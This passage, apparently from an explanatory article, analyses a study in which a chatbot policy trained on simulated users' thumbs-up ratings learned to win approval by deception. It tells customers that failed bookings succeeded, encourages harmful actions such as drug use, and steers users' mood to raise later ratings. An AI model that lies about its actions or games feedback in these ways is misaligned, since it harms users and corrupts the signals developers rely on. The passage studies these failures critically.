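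The experiment also does not show that the policy's tactics would persuade real people. The simulated users had fixed weights, so the policy was in effect searching for answers that would score well with a frozen language model simulating a person. Most of the simulated users were the same model as the policy. A phrase that won a thumbs up from Llama 3 might not have worked on people. This doubt applies less to the lies about bookings, because anyone who cannot see the failed tool call lacks the information to reject them.

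Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly deploying such a policy to real people would have been expensive and potentially unethical. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of users gives such feedback. They also cite Wen and colleagues' study, in which real people approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, as a conservative estimate of what would happen with users. That support is weaker than it seemed in 2024, because Carroll later helped to show that the training software in that study had cut off most of each story. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were also judging whether answers were correct, which is a poor guide to how someone would rate encouragement to take drugs.

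### Why users differ from annotators

Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than annotators because a policy has more information about them, sometimes including memories of earlier conversations. With unknown annotators, it can learn only tactics that work on average. This argument is convincing for tactics that depend on the person, such as agreeing with their politics.

Users may be better judges of other errors than annotators. Lambert points out that RLHF developers assume contractors' ratings in a controlled setting reflect what later users want. But an annotator has to guess why a user asked for a recipe or a piece of code. A user who runs the code also finds out whether it works, which an annotator with a few minutes may not. A persuasive but wrong answer could therefore get a high rating from the annotator and a low one from the user.

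The form of the feedback also matters. An annotator usually compares two answers to the same prompt, so the difficulty of the question and the annotator's mood affect the judgment of both. A thumbs rating applies to a single answer and doesn't control for either factor. A happy user may approve of a mediocre reply, and a user with an impossible request may reject a good one. In a longer conversation, the policy can influence the user's mood and so raise later ratings without improving later answers. Williams and colleagues built this effect into their third kind of conversation, in which users who chose the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly.

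Developers also have less control over users than over annotators. They can give annotators written rules, pay them for accuracy and remove careless ones, but users decide for themselves when to give a rating and what it means. Indirect signals, such as a user closing the tab, don't require a rating, but Lambert warns that making the reward more specific carries a strong risk of instability and of giving reinforcement learning more to exploit.

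A rating reflects only what the user knows when giving it. The simulated customer who gave a thumbs up for a ticket that did not exist was reacting to the chatbot's message. A real customer would discover the problem when they tried to travel. Asking for the rating after the travel date would correct this error without changing the reward model, but the developer would wait longer for each score and would lose ratings from customers who never reply.
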